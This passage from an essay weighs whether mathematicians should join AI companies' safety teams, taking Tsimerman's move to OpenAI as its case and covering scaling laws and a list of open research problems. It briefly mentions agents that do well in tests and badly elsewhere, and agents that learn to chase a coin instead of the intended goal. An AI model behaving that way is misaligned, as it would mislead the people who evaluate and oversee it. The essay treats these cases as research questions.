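Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI's safety team at a press conference on 23 July 2026, just after receiving the Fields Medal. Cohen reports that Tsimerman is on leave from the University of Toronto and does not regard the move as leaving mathematics. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) attributes the move to Tsimerman's beliefs that AI safety is the most important question of our time and that the best place to work on it is inside an AI laboratory. The day after the announcement, Tsimerman told Understanding AI about trying to use the publicity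 to direct other people into the field.

Spektrum, a German science magazine, reported harsh criticism of the decision. Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared it to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. The comparison depends on safety work making little use of a mathematician's talent. It would be fair if the work were mainly running tests, but much less so if it meant finding proofs about systems of agents.

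The more serious objection is to working for AI companies. In the letter *Mathematics and the LLM*, Gualtieri (2026), a mathematician at Toronto, accuses them of exploiting mathematics for private gain, calls them "essentially military cyberwarfare facilities", and writes that we should not expect them to solve alignment. Gualtieri recalls that Grothendieck, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, resigned from a research institute in 1970 after learning that 5% of its operating funds came from the French defence ministry. Without naming anyone, Gualtieri then asks how Grothendieck would react to leading mathematicians who take comfortable jobs in the military-industrial complex.

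A company can have good commercial reasons to make its products safe, and its employees can do honest research. But the company can also decide which risks they study, what they publish and whether a worrying result delays a release. A famous mathematician may lend the company credibility without influencing any of these decisions. Tsimerman has at least welcomed an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked for US infrastructure that could pause or slow AI development.

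Whether a mathematician has to work inside a laboratory depends on the problem. Observing the most powerful models during training requires a company's cooperation. But MAIS-03 to MAIS-08 concern small or abstract networks, so anyone can work on them at a university, and much of the experimental work on real language models uses openly released ones such as Pythia. Tsimerman's argument about the best place to work is therefore strongest for problems outside Levine's list.

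Several groups are looking for a middle course. Gualtieri accepts partnerships between companies and universities if they are housed at the universities, and consulting work if its confidentiality agreements expire. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from academia, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships among universities, industry and government agencies "to advance discovery, human understanding, and AI safety", with guidance from the mathematics community. It also recommends that departments make it easier to move between sectors, through flexible leave and joint appointments. Safety is one of three aims in one of ten main recommendations, so the report supports collaboration on safety without making it the top priority.

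AGMAI, a group of nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay, is an existing example of independence. OpenAI had approached some of them about forming an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. They publish their recommendations and will advise any AI company whose models could greatly affect mathematics. Their first task was to advise on the release of OpenAI's mathematical results, not on safety, and they cannot decide what a company does.

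Tsimerman helped to organise a meeting of about 40 mathematicians at OpenAI on how education and research should change once AI surpasses people at mathematics. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "there's not consensus" about what mathematicians want.

Some critics would rather keep mathematicians out of AI laboratories. The mathematician who started *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that leading colleagues are going to OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about the risk of human extinction. The same mathematician thinks it would be much easier to persuade academics not to join AI companies than to turn them into safety researchers.

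Mathematicians can also take part in the debate about AI without doing research on it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wants mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists to press AI companies to control the pace of progress and solve alignment. Levine writes that until we have a sound science of AI, it may be safest not to build the most powerful systems. A mathematician can support a pause while working on the problems it would give people time to solve.

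### Theory that makes models more capable

A better theory of neural networks could also help companies build more powerful ones before anyone can control them. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that mathematics has so far mainly made this problem worse. Companies want mathematicians for reasons besides safety. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, says that people in business see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

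Scaling laws are an example of a quantitative theory with this effect. Williamson gives the typical form

$$L(N, D) = L_\infty + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the amount of training data, $L_\infty$ is the lowest loss that any model could reach, and the other letters are constants found by experiment. Suppose $\alpha = 0.3$. Making a model ten times larger then halves the second term, since $10^{-0.3} \approx 0.5$. A company can therefore estimate what it will gain from a larger model before paying for it. In Williamson's view, such laws largely explain the enormous investment in AI over the past five years.

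If somebody explained where the exponents come from and showed how to raise $\alpha$ to 0.4, halving the same term would take about 5.7 times as many weights rather than ten times as many. That would be a major advance in the theory of training and would probably speed up AI progress.

Some results carry more of this risk than others. A theorem about which directions in a dictionary are genuine would help people who inspect models more than people who train them. Sparse models like OpenAI's need far more computation than ordinary ones, so nobody would train them to get a more capable model. With theories of training, the safety benefits are harder to separate from gains in capability. If we could predict which goal an agent will learn, we could avoid dangerous goals, but we could also train more competent agents with fewer failed attempts.

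Some people reply that companies will find the useful results anyway, perhaps with their own AI. That may be true, but AI might then find the safety results too, which would undermine the fourth premise. To justify the work, a mathematician has to argue that it would speed up progress on safety more than progress on capability. This is hard to judge in advance, but the case is clearly stronger for inspecting finished models than for developing general theories of how to train them.

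### Exact problems and important ones

People have tried to recruit mathematicians to AI safety before. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls that between about 2012 and 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) often presented alignment as a mathematical problem and made some attempt to divide it into attractive pieces. MIRI later mostly gave up hope of completing its technical agenda in time.

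Other participants explain that this was hard because many of the problems are either ill defined or too difficult. Programs vary so much that it is hard to prove anything about them in general, and mathematicians make progress only where they find enough structure. When the concepts are unclear, someone has to make them precise while keeping them relevant to AI. One participant doubts that pointing newcomers to the parts that matter is even feasible.

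MIRI's experience is a warning, but only partly comparable, because much of its work was about idealised agents that nobody had built. Interpretability researchers can study trained networks and test a definition by changing an activation. Exact work can still fail to answer the question it was meant to answer, as two of Levine's problems show.

MAIS-02 builds on the theorem that an agent's choices reveal its model of the world. Ten queries were enough to locate a switch in the antibiotic example, but only because we could see the system's policy exactly. If the system chooses partly at random, each query gives only one sample, and it takes about a hundred samples to distinguish a 60% chance of recommending the drug from a 50% chance. Ten queries could therefore become a thousand. The question in MAIS-02 is how many experiments are enough in general.

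This is a well-posed and useful question in statistics. But it keeps the theorem's requirement of low regret under every local intervention, so solving it would not give us a way to examine agents that do well in tests and badly elsewhere.

MAIS-04 has a different weakness. It uses coherence, the largest overlap between two feature directions, to measure how hard a network's features are to separate. But the best arrangement of four features in a plane had the worst possible coherence, even though a ReLU could recover each feature perfectly. Anyone who proved a theorem about coherence would still have to show that coherence measures how hard features are to separate.

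One way to choose among these problems is to ask what an engineer would do differently if they knew the answer. MAIS-08 does well by this standard. If we knew how often an agent still learns to go right, rather than toward the coin, when the coin is moved in a given fraction of training episodes, we could decide how varied the training needs to be. We could also check a proposed formula for this frequency without trusting its author, human or AI, by training a few thousand two-neuron networks and counting how many move away from the coin.
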